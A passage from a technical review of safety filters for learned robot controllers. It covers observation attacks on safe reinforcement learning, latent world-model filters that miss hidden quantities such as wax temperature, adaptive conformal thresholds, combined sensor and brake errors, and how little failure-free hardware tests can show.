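Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because training for reward pushes a policy towards the safety limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) was the first formal study of observation errors in safe reinforcement learning. It proves that if some policies earn more reward than the best permitted policy by exceeding the cost limit, the best permitted policy's expected cost equals the limit exactly.

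The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the cost limit is 5, a permitted policy has a cost of 3 and a reward of 100, and a forbidden one has a cost of 25 and a reward of 150. A policy that follows the forbidden one in one of every 11 episodes has an average cost of exactly 5 and an average reward of about 104.5. The permitted policy was therefore not optimal, and the same argument applies to any policy whose cost is below the limit. An optimal policy's cost is already at the limit, so any observation error that raises it breaks the limit.

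Liu and colleagues search for harmful errors within a small range around each true observation. One attack chooses the observation that leads to the highest future cost, and another chooses the one that leads to the highest future reward. The second attack can be harmful too. If it raises an optimal policy's reward, it must also push the cost over the limit, because no policy within the limit earns more than the optimal one.

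The experiments used simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ant" robots. In the Run tasks, the robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit or leaving its lane. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The table shows the average cost per episode, with a limit of 5. The last column shows how much adversarial training reduces reward when there is no noise.

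| Task | Largest error | No noise | Random noise | Maximum-reward attack | Same attack after adversarial training | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 78.8 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
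| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 34% |

In Car-Run, errors of at most 0.05 in each observed quantity raised the cost of a 200-step episode from 0.16 to 184. The reward rose by 11%, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. Random errors, which are more relevant to ordinary sensors, also pushed the cost over the limit in four of the six tasks.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results, because the trained policies had costs below the cost limit, some close to zero. The Car-Run policy probably drives just under the speed limit, which incurs no cost until a speed reading is slightly too low. The average cost therefore doesn't show how close a policy is to violating the constraint.

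Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the cost under attack, which depends on the size of the error and on how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its observations. Like other bounds of this kind, it grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the largest possible discounted cost is 200, but the bound exceeds 7,000 even if the worst observation error changes the policy's action probabilities by only 0.01.

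### Training against observation errors

Adversarial training exposes the policy to observations that an attack has altered, with errors that grow as training proceeds. This brought the cost under the maximum-reward attack below the limit in five of the six tasks, but the policies lost 11% to 49% of their reward. Policies trained with random noise lost much less reward but had little protection against the worst case. In Car-Run, this training reduced the cost under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0 but left the cost under attack at 184.

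A policy that stays within the limit under the worst possible errors of a given size is safe under all errors of that size. But the attacks rely on learned critics and a gradient search, so they may miss the worst errors. For example, the Drone-Circle policy in the table had a cost of 2.4 under the attack used in training, but 12.3 under an attack that tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible.

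*TCRL* (2026) considers errors that are correlated over time, such as those from a drifting sensor. It estimates the worst-case cost during training without constructing an attacker. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that an attacker does not need access to the policy's internals.

The same paper's results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues on the best defence. It found that adversarial training protected policies inconsistently, while a penalty on changes in the policy's output under altered observations reduced the harm from attacks. In Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments, such a penalty left most policies unsafe under strong attacks, and adversarial training worked better. The two studies used different attacks, so a defence that works against one kind of observation error may not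 work against another.

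## Learned perception and quantities the sensors do not show

The margins in the previous section cover errors in known quantities, such as a speed reading that is wrong by 0.5 m/s. For many tasks, engineers cannot list the quantities that matter. No standard set of variables describes an open bag of sweets or a pan of melting wax, so a camera-guided robot that handles such things often relies on a description of the scene that a neural network has learned to produce. The safety filter then works on this description, which may lack something that safety depends on.

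### A safety filter on a learned code

Such a system has three learned parts. An encoder E compresses the camera image, often together with earlier ones, into a list of numbers z, called the code or latent state. A dynamics model f predicts the next code from the current code and action. The encoder and dynamics model together form a world model. A failure classifier ℓ, trained on recorded images labelled "safe" or "failure", outputs a positive number for codes that look safe and a negative number for codes that show a failure, such as spilled sweets.

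Reinforcement learning then computes a safety value function V from the same equation as before, with codes in place of states and the classifier's output ℓ(z) as the present margin. Training uses predicted codes, so the robot does not have to move. The same process produces a safety policy trained to keep V high. At run time, the filter evaluates V at the code predicted to follow the proposed action and switches to the safety policy if the value is below a threshold.

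The measurement-robust condition would need a bound on the estimation error, and a code has no physical units in which to state one. An engineer can compare a predicted code with the code of the next image, but a difference of 0.3 might correspond to a millimetre or a metre. The classifier doesn't help, because yes/no labels contain no distances. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) points out that such classifiers don't measure how close a code is to failure. Its filter measures how similar the current code is to the code of an image showing the failure, with a threshold calibrated on labelled pairs of images. But the filter applies this threshold to V, a learned approximation whose errors the paper assumes are small.

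### States that share a code

Suppose the braking car's encoder receives one image at a time. A single image shows the distance to the wall but not the speed, so the code contains only the distance. At 8 m from the wall, a parked car has a margin of h = 8 m, while a car moving at 10 m/s has h = −2 m and is about to crash. Both cars produce the same code, so the filter must treat them the same way.

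Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculate what this costs. For each code, the designer picks one reference state, and the learned barrier function must never exceed the true h of that state. The true margin then satisfies

h ≥ −(Lk/α + D).

The first term is the familiar loss from model error. Here k is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the code, L is the steepness of the learned barrier function, and α sets how fast the margin may shrink. D, the fiber defect, is the most that h can fall below its reference value among states with the same code. For a car with a top speed of 10 m/s and a parked car as the reference, D is 10 m. A sharper camera or a better dynamics model does not change D, but an encoder that takes two consecutive images as input can recover the speed.

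D can also be infinite. In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track that extends 2 m to each side, and the code contains only the pole's angle and its rate of change. The pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position, so the dynamics model can be exact. Two simulated runs had identical codes and commands throughout, yet one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No program that reads only codes and commands can tell these runs apart. D remains finite if the hidden quantity stays within a limited range on its own.

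Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the code. The average model error was higher with the extra loss (1.29) than without it (0.96), but the estimated median of D was much lower, at 0.03 instead of 0.80, on a scale where h is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. A low model error is therefore not evidence that a code contains the information needed for safety.

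### Wax that overheats unseen

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this problem on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. They trained one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded trajectories. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

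With infrared, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, but with colour alone it failed to in 17 of 20. Kim and colleagues call this failure an estimation gap, because the observations do not show whether the constraint is currently violated.

The colour-only filter took over at about 69 °C on average, earlier than the infrared filter at about 71 °C, so its problem was not simply a late reaction. Once it took over, its safety policy usually left the pan where it was. A simulation suggests why. In the simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot surface and must leave before it overheats, but the colour image shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left. The colour-only safety policy learned to stay on the hot surface, where no damage was visible. With infrared images, the policy accelerated off the surface.

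### Why accuracy hid the problem

To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an image reveals about the safety label. Let Y be the label ("safe" or "unsafe") and X the image. The mutual information is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Y | X) is hard to compute, so the average log loss of a simple linear classifier trained on the code replaces it. This loss is never smaller than H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing that bound by H(Y) estimates the share of the uncertainty that the image removes.

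Suppose 10% of the images are unsafe. A classifier that gives every image a 90% chance of being "safe" is right 90% of the time. Its log loss is 0.47 bits, which equals the entropy of the label, so the measure is zero. The wax data were similarly unbalanced, with about 10% unsafe outcomes in a separate test of the models' predictions.

| Task and sensor | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
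|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 22% | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 80% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 85% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour | 96% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch | 22% | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 97% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The colour camera's image removes only 22% of the uncertainty, even though accuracy is 87%. An engineer who already reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, would also have noticed the problem, since guessing would score 50%. The new measure makes the difference larger.

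### Rice that the camera cannot see

The rice rows in the table come from a second experiment, in which the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or filled with rice, and more than five visible grains counted as a spill. The colour camera detects spills almost perfectly, which explains the 96%, but it cannot show whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, because the robot can recognise the failure only after it has happened.

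The filter in this task used a world model and a classifier, with no learned value function. The world model predicted the outcome of the next 16 actions, called a chunk, and the classifier computed the highest probability of a spill during the chunk. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model put this probability below 20% for more than half of the chunks that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper put it below 20% for only one such chunk.

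The colour-only model was probably too optimistic, even for a model with no information about the contents. The bottle was empty in half of the training runs, so the model should assign a steep tilt a probability of roughly one half.

The standard test on recorded sequences also did not reveal this gap, because both models predicted the outcome correctly in about 98% of cases. The difference was visible only in cases where the models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in 75% of those.

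### What the remedies cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that takes only colour images as input but reconstructs both the colour and the infrared image, so the infrared camera is needed only during training. With a filter based on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training could not add information to the colour image, and the share of uncertainty removed was still only 15%. The robot had learned that lifting the pan helps, but not when lifting becomes necessary. Without infrared at run time, it lifted the pan at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 °C, so it sometimes lifted the pan long before it had to. With infrared, the average was 71 °C and the standard deviation 1.5 °C.

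For the rice, they kept the models and recalibrated the filter. They applied conformal prediction to the predicted spill probabilities of 50 chunks that had caused spills, choosing a threshold that would let through at most about 12% of such chunks. The filter with touch had to stop any chunk with a predicted spill probability of 24% or more, while the colour-only filter had to stop any chunk at 2% or more.

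With a filled bottle, both filters allowed spills in 14% of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. Since 18% is hardly more than 14%, the colour-only filter barely distinguished full bottles from empty ones. It kept spills close to the target by refusing most pours of either kind.

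### How many safe actions a filter refuses

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this conservatism for three kinds of code at the same rate of missed hazards. In its simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball to a goal, and there is a randomly placed block. The block appears only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed also come from other sensors. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards.

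Their overlap measure groups similar codes and actions into cells, then calculates the share of safe actions that lie in cells with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any hazard in the data. For example, if a cell contains 99 safe actions and one hazard, the filter can avoid the hazard only by refusing all 100.

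Of the three codes, the first is the planner's own, trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same model with label prediction added to its training, and the third comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each code has its own trained classifier, which scores how dangerous an action is. The classifier's threshold is set at the 11th lowest of its scores for 598 hazards from separate episodes, so that the filter misses about 2% of hazards.

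| Code | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Missed hazards involving the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's code | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Planner's code, trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety code | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

The refusal rates are lower than the overlaps because the classifier can separate actions within a cell. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but far more runs ended in a collision.

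The choice of code matters because the planner's code does not represent the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the safety code distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs, while the filter on the planner's code distinguished them in none. Adding the labels to the planner's training raised the latter figure to only 10%.

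All three filters met the 2% target over all hazards, but the first missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. A guarantee about the average hazard can therefore hold while a filter misses too many hazards of a kind that its code does not represent. The calibration also used random actions instead of the planner's. With the safety code, 6% of the planner's runs ended at a wall, more than with the other two codes.

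The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than it refused with the safety code. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so the ranking of the three designs may not hold elsewhere.

### Thresholds that adapt to prediction errors

A fixed threshold becomes unreliable when the robot meets conditions that were rare in training. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which adjusts the threshold while the robot runs. Before each action, the filter predicts a safety value. After the action, it computes the value again using the new image and records how much higher the prediction was. It then raises the threshold by q, chosen so that a share 1 − p of the recorded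 errors is no larger than q.

The number p changes after every step:

p ← p + η(0.2 − error)

Here 0.2 is the target error rate in the car experiment below, and "error" is 1 if the value fell short by more than q and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.05, each error lowers p by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. Once p is close to zero, q becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over. The rule works like Zhang and colleagues' counter, which limits the share of unsafe trials.

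This guarantees the share of errors only as a long-run average. If p starts at 0.2, the share of errors over T steps is at most 0.2 + 17/T, or about 22% for 1,000 steps. For the braking car's 20-step stop, the bound exceeds 100%. After a long period without errors, p can be as high as 1. It then takes 25 errors in a row to bring p down to zero, so the rule allows errors at all 20 steps of the stop.

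The guarantee also applies to learned values rather than true states. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft safety guarantee, and they don't assume that the safety policy is actually safe.

In tests of ACoFi, a step counted as unsafe when the learned value fell below the required level. A simulated car with random disturbances to its speed and steering had 2.4 unsafe steps per run of about 600 steps with ACoFi, compared with 3.4 with a fixed threshold. In a harder Safety Gymnasium task with runs of 1,000 steps, ACoFi with a target error rate of 10% reduced the number from 140 to 20. The robot reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a filter.

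Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case that ACoFi misses. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi compares two values from the same learned function, so they can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement among several learned models, another common warning signal, also stayed low until the collision.

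Their own filter compares the predicted code with the code of the next image. It sets a radius from the recent differences and uses the lowest V within that radius of the predicted code. In the slippery zone, the difference rose at once and the filter steered the car away. They also tested it on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

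This bound also concerns an average. With the settings used on the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the difference exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The method also cannot detect a quantity that never affects the code, such as the position of the cart on its track.

### Margins that grow on unfamiliar images

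When a network does estimate named quantities, such as the distance and direction of an obstacle, the measurement-robust condition applies again. But the condition's error bound comes from familiar images, and the error on unfamiliar ones can be much larger. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) lets the bound grow with an uncertainty score for each image. The score is either the disagreement among five separately trained networks or the output of SCOD, a method that needs only one network and measures how unlike the training data an input is.

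The margin at run time is the current score multiplied by the largest ratio of estimation error to score found on a set of familiar images with known true states. With SCOD on a simulated race car, the distance margin is about 16 cm for a typical familiar laser scan and about 40 cm for unfamiliar scans, which score about 2.5 times as high.

The race car's network had learned from small round obstacles, and the test used large squares, triangles and stars. Each filter had 1,000 runs.

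| Filter | Collisions | Stuck | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 18.0% | 18.4% | 63.6% |
| ATOM-CBF, SCOD | 0% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| ATOM-CBF, five networks | 0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera trained on clear images of a sphere, then approached a cube in fog-like light. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with ATOM-CBF.

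ATOM-CBF applies its margin at every step, but there is no proof that the margin is large enough. Conformal guarantees require new images to resemble the calibration images, and ATOM-CBF is meant for images that differ from them. With SCOD, the true distance was within the margin in only 20.6% of the race car's steps, so the theorem behind the measurement-robust condition cannot explain why there were no collisions. A likely reason is that the condition bounds each term separately. This added an extra metre in the braking car example, and here it may have compensated for a margin that was too small.

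The result also depends on which calibration images the designer leaves out. Yun and Azizan discard images with unusual scores, because an ordinary error divided by a very low score gives a very large ratio. When they kept nearly all images, the distance ratio more than doubled and the race car reached its goal in 28% of runs instead of 96%.

The margin grows only when the image itself looks unfamiliar. A slippery floor that looks like any other would probably not raise the score.

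## When the errors act together, and what safety margins cost

A real car can have an inaccurate network, inaccurate sensors and weak brakes at once. Suppose its network has learned a stopping distance 0.5 m too short, its distance sensor reads 0.5 m too long, its speed sensor reads 0.5 m/s too low, and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s² instead of 5. The car coasts until the last moment the filter permits, with the speed sensor reading 10 m/s. The table shows how many more metres the car would then need to stop safely.

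| Error | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Learned stopping distance | 0.50 m |
| Distance reading | 0.50 m |
| Speed reading | 1.03 m |
| Weak brakes | 2.50 m |
| Sum of the four | 4.53 m |
| All four in the same stop | 4.78 m |

With all four errors, the car starts full braking when its distance reading is 9.5 m. The wall is really 9 m away and the car is moving at 10.5 m/s, so it needs 10.5²/(2 × 4) = 13.78 m to stop. It hits the wall at 6.2 m/s, or 22 km/h. Weak brakes alone, the worst single error, led to an impact at 4.5 m/s.

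### Why separate margins are too small

The two distance errors add up, because each shifts the wall by a fixed amount. The speed error and the weak brakes interact, so their effects multiply. The square of the true speed is 10.25 higher than the square of the measured speed. Good brakes need 10.25/(2 × 5) = 1.03 m to remove that excess, but weak brakes need 10.25/(2 × 4) = 1.28 m, which accounts for the missing quarter of a metre.

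A designer who tests each error on its own never sees this extra distance. If the designer adds the four margins together, the car still has 0.26 m too little room to stop and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. At 20 m/s the shortfall doubles to 0.51 m. These distances are small, but they invalidate a proof that has no other slack.

A remedy for one error can also increase another. Nanayakkara and colleagues' protection against measurement errors can produce abrupt commands that motors that respond with a lag cannot follow, and this can increase the model error.

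Bounding the total shortfall directly is safer. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does this for model errors. It defines a "barrier loss", which measures how much the mismatch between model and machine weakens the barrier condition. Any margin at least as large as this loss is sufficient, but the loss is evaluated at the true state, so sensor error still needs separate treatment.

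### When no action passes the test

Large margins cause the opposite problem. With a margin c in every step, the barrier condition becomes

h(f(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − a) h(x).

Full braking keeps the car's h constant, so no action passes the test unless h is at least c/a. With a = 0.1 and a margin c of 0.2 m per step for weak brakes, the car must keep h at 2 m or more. If the designer adds 0.3 m per step for network and sensor errors, the minimum rises to 5 m. A car parked 4 m from the wall then fails the test whatever it does, because the margin covers errors that can't occur while the car is parked.

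Margins can also make the filter reject a passable gap, as they did in Van Dolderen's simulation, even if each margin alone would leave enough room. A machine 3 m wide has 1 m to spare on each side of a 5 m corridor. Three margins of 0.4 m add up to 1.2 m, so the filter rejects every path through the corridor. Driving more slowly helps when the margins depend on speed. At a measured speed of 5 m/s, the total margin for the braking car's four errors is 2.28 m instead of 4.78 m.

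The controller must still send some command when no action passes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed order of responses:

1. Carry out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in the operating range.
2. Reverse to the most recent state in which some action passed.
3. Search again with more candidate actions and a shorter horizon.
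4. Ask a human operator to take over.

The paper also recommends that engineers report the robot's collision rate together with how often it uses these responses, because a robot could avoid every collision by always stopping.

For some machines, stopping is itself a hazard. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, and that cutting the power can release a load. *Safe-ROS* (2025) adds that a robot may stop in a dangerous place. For humanoids, *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats the safety of an emergency stop as something that depends on the current state and has to be learned. But a learned monitor can also have false-safe states, in which it classifies an unsafe stop as safe.

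Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, compared two simpler responses to conflicting constraints on a simulated humanoid. Their filter changes a walking policy's commands to respect limits on joint position, speed and torque and to prevent self-collisions. On uneven ground, these constraints sometimes conflicted, and the filter had no solution in about 5% of cases with one version and 11% with another. The robot then either damped its joints or used the policy's original command with only the torque capped.

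Neither response was clearly better. In 200 trials per controller, the robot stayed up for a median of 10 to 11 seconds with either response or with no filter. Unfiltered runs mostly ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit, whereas filtered runs more often ended in a fall. The filter's constraints did not include balance, so its guarantee did not cover falls.

### Failures with a shared cause

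Errors often have a common cause, so all four can be large in the same stop. Heavy rain, for example, reduces the tyres' grip, blurs the camera image and makes it unlike the training images, all at the same time. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, they would rarely all reach their worst values together, and it would be reasonable to combine the four shortfalls by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2.8 m instead of 4.5 m.

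Layers of protection are also less effective when their errors act together. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 1% of approaches, and the filter misses 1% of dangerous actions. If these failures are independent, a crash occurs in one approach in 10,000. If both failures come from the same wrong distance reading, a crash occurs in one approach in 100. A fallback controller that uses the same reading does not reduce this rate.

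According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues, a failure in shared scheduling, memory, power or state estimation can disable a policy and its safeguards together. In the Safe-ROS prototype, the safety system ran on the same hardware as the robot's controller and shared some of its software, although the design allows separate hardware and sensors. On Muraccioli and colleagues' humanoid, the policy's training and the filter used the same model of the robot's body, so an error in that model can cause both the policy and the filter to go wrong in the same situations.

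*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring this dependence by the share of critical hazards for which some protection, such as a mechanical stop or an independently enforced speed limit, works without the learned policy. This helps find hazards whose protections all depend on the policy, but it does not account for sensors that the protections share. A robot could score 100% while all its protections rely on one camera. A second distance sensor with its own processor would protect the braking car from a wrong reading, but not from weak brakes, because every layer uses the same brakes.

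### Why a perfect filter costs no performance

According to Hsu and colleagues, a perfect safety filter does not make a policy worse at its task, although engineers often assume that any safety filter must. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove Hsu and colleagues' claim for reinforcement learning in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. In every state s of the maximal safe set, a perfect filter φ replaces any action a that could take the system out of the set with a safe action φ(s, a). It leaves safe actions unchanged (φ(s, a) = a).

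During training, the filter is part of the environment. The policy proposes a, the machine executes φ(s, a), and the policy receives the reward for the executed action. The best value it can achieve therefore satisfies

V(s) = max_a { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action.

The proof, in an extended version (2025), compares the filtered environment with the problem of finding the best policy that never leaves the safe set. Both have the same equation, except that the second problem takes the maximum over only safe actions and has no filter. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are equal. With γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal too. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is therefore within ε of the best safe policy when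 it runs behind the same filter.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics do not change over time. Brakes that wear down violate the last assumption. The theorem covers only the final result of training, so it doesn't rule out slower training.

Margins break the first assumption because they remove safe states from the set. The argument still works for the smaller set if some action always keeps the system inside it and the filter leaves all such actions unchanged. The comparison is then with the best policy that stays inside the smaller set, which may be much worse than the best policy for the full set. The performance lost to safety then comes from the size of the margins rather than from filtering itself. With a margin of 4.78 m, for example, the car has to start braking about half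 a second earlier.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the performance loss for shields, which restrict actions in a similar way, when the model is learned. One version of the bound applies to a policy that switches to a more cautious one after T steps. Switching later loses less reward but gives the model's errors more time to accumulate.

### What survives when the filter is learned

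Oh and colleagues tested two filters, both with a learned fallback policy, on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium. The first filter used a learned safety value function. Violations still occurred during training, but there were fewer than with constrained policy optimisation or unfiltered soft actor-critic. The second filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the robot came safely to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

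So the performance result seems to hold fairly well when the filter makes errors, but the safety result does not. The second filter avoided violations because it checked actions in a simulator that matched the test environment exactly. But an exact simulator is not always enough. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) used one to filter policies that control simulated robot arms from images and instructions. Safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination it rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, so nearly 9% of episodes were still unsafe even with no model error.

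In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to games between two robots. They proved that if both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. They then trained four-legged robots for a game in which the attacker must reach a line before time runs out and the defender must stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

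Wu and colleagues' filter is a neural network trained against a simulated adversary. The filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none. They also added the filter to policies trained without it. The table shows the simulated results, with 31,200 games per method.

| Training method | Safe, no filter | Safe, filter | Won, no filter | Won, filter |
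|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 69.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 68.9% | 76.6% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 46.9% | 71.4% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 67.6% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Training behind the filter | – | 87.9% | – | 77.5% |

With a perfect filter, the last row would show 100% safe games from safe starting positions. The actual robot violated a constraint in about one game in eight, and in one in ten in a second version of the game where both robots attack. The performance advantage held up much better than safety did. Wu and colleagues state that a guarantee for imperfect filters is still an open problem.

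The first row shows the risk of adding a filter only at the end. Safety did not change, and the robot's win rate fell by 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to policies that keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupts them. *FAITH* (2026) found a similar effect with another learned filter. When the policy did not train through the filter, its return fell and safety became slightly worse.

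### What a test without failures can support

Hardware tests include all the errors at once, but they are usually short. The formula for randomly sampled states also applies to whole trials. After n trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues give the exact values as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. To show that a car fails in fewer than one stop in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 stops without a failure. The trials must also be independent. Repeated runs with the same set-up and operator may share errors, and an episode of 1,000 time steps still counts as one trial.

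Wu and colleagues tested their robot against a human in ten trials with the robot as attacker and ten with it as defender. The errors included the learned filter's own inaccuracy, the difference between simulator and robot, and human tactics absent from training. Position errors were probably small, since an external system followed trackers on both players. The robot achieved its goal in seven trials in each role. It violated a constraint in two trials as attacker and one as defender. With two violations in ten trials, the true violation rate as attacker could be from about 3% to 56%.

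The next best policy had four violations as attacker, so ten trials are too few to show that the filtered policy is safer on hardware. A policy trained with constrained policy optimisation had no violations in its ten trials as defender, which is compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. It also never won, because it crossed the field without challenging the human.

Muraccioli and colleagues ran each version of their filter on a real Unitree H1 humanoid for about a minute. The main error was in the model, because the robot weighed over 8 kg more than in its official description, a difference of over a tenth of its weight, and they could correct this only partly. An additional program used the robot's sensors to estimate the remaining force errors, but with a delay.

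Violations fell from 10.04 per second without the filter to 0.80 with the better version. Nearly all of this improvement came from torque limits, which the filter can enforce on its own commands without predicting the motion. Joint speed limits do require a prediction, and violations of them fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second with the better version and rose to 1.32 with the other. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, neither version had any violations. If violations are independent, observing none in a minute is compatible with a true rate of up to three per minute.

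In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) tested a 23-tonne machine in construction-site conditions. It had a satellite positioning receiver, a steering angle sensor and a motion sensor, but no measurement of the engaged gear, the hydraulic pressure or the soil. A learned policy proposed speed and steering commands, and a filter checked them with a simple model that assumed flat ground. If the filter found no solution, the machine would follow a stored plan that ended in a stop.

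The margin was based on the largest position error found by comparing the model's predictions with recorded drives, including a full stop at the end. This captures the combined effect of several errors, including their interactions. But the comparison misses a constant offset in the satellite position, because the offset shifts the predicted and measured positions equally. The error on the next drive can also exceed the largest recorded error, with a probability of about 1/(n + 1) after n independent recordings of similar drives.

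Roullier and colleagues deliberately planned a path so close to the walls that the machine would have hit them without a correction. The filter kept the machine's sides about 0.5 m from the walls. New commands came every 0.28 seconds on average instead of the planned 0.25, and one took 0.59 seconds, longer than the filter's design allows for. This did no harm because the machine was moving slowly at the time. They report a single production cycle, and one success rules out only failure rates over 95% by the formula above. The measured clearance is more informative, but only for this path and ground.

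Their simulations also show that the performance lost to safety depends on more than the margins. They tested three filters with identical constraints on the same obstacles. The first corrected only the next command, and the machine got stuck in front of the first obstacle. The second planned several steps ahead, and the machine finished in 177 seconds. The third also steered the machine back to its intended path after each obstacle, which cut the time to 137 seconds.

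Testing combinations of errors requires many more trials. If each of the braking car's four errors is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations. Testing each with 20 stops would take 320 trials. Even if none failed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate for any one combination would still be 13.9%.
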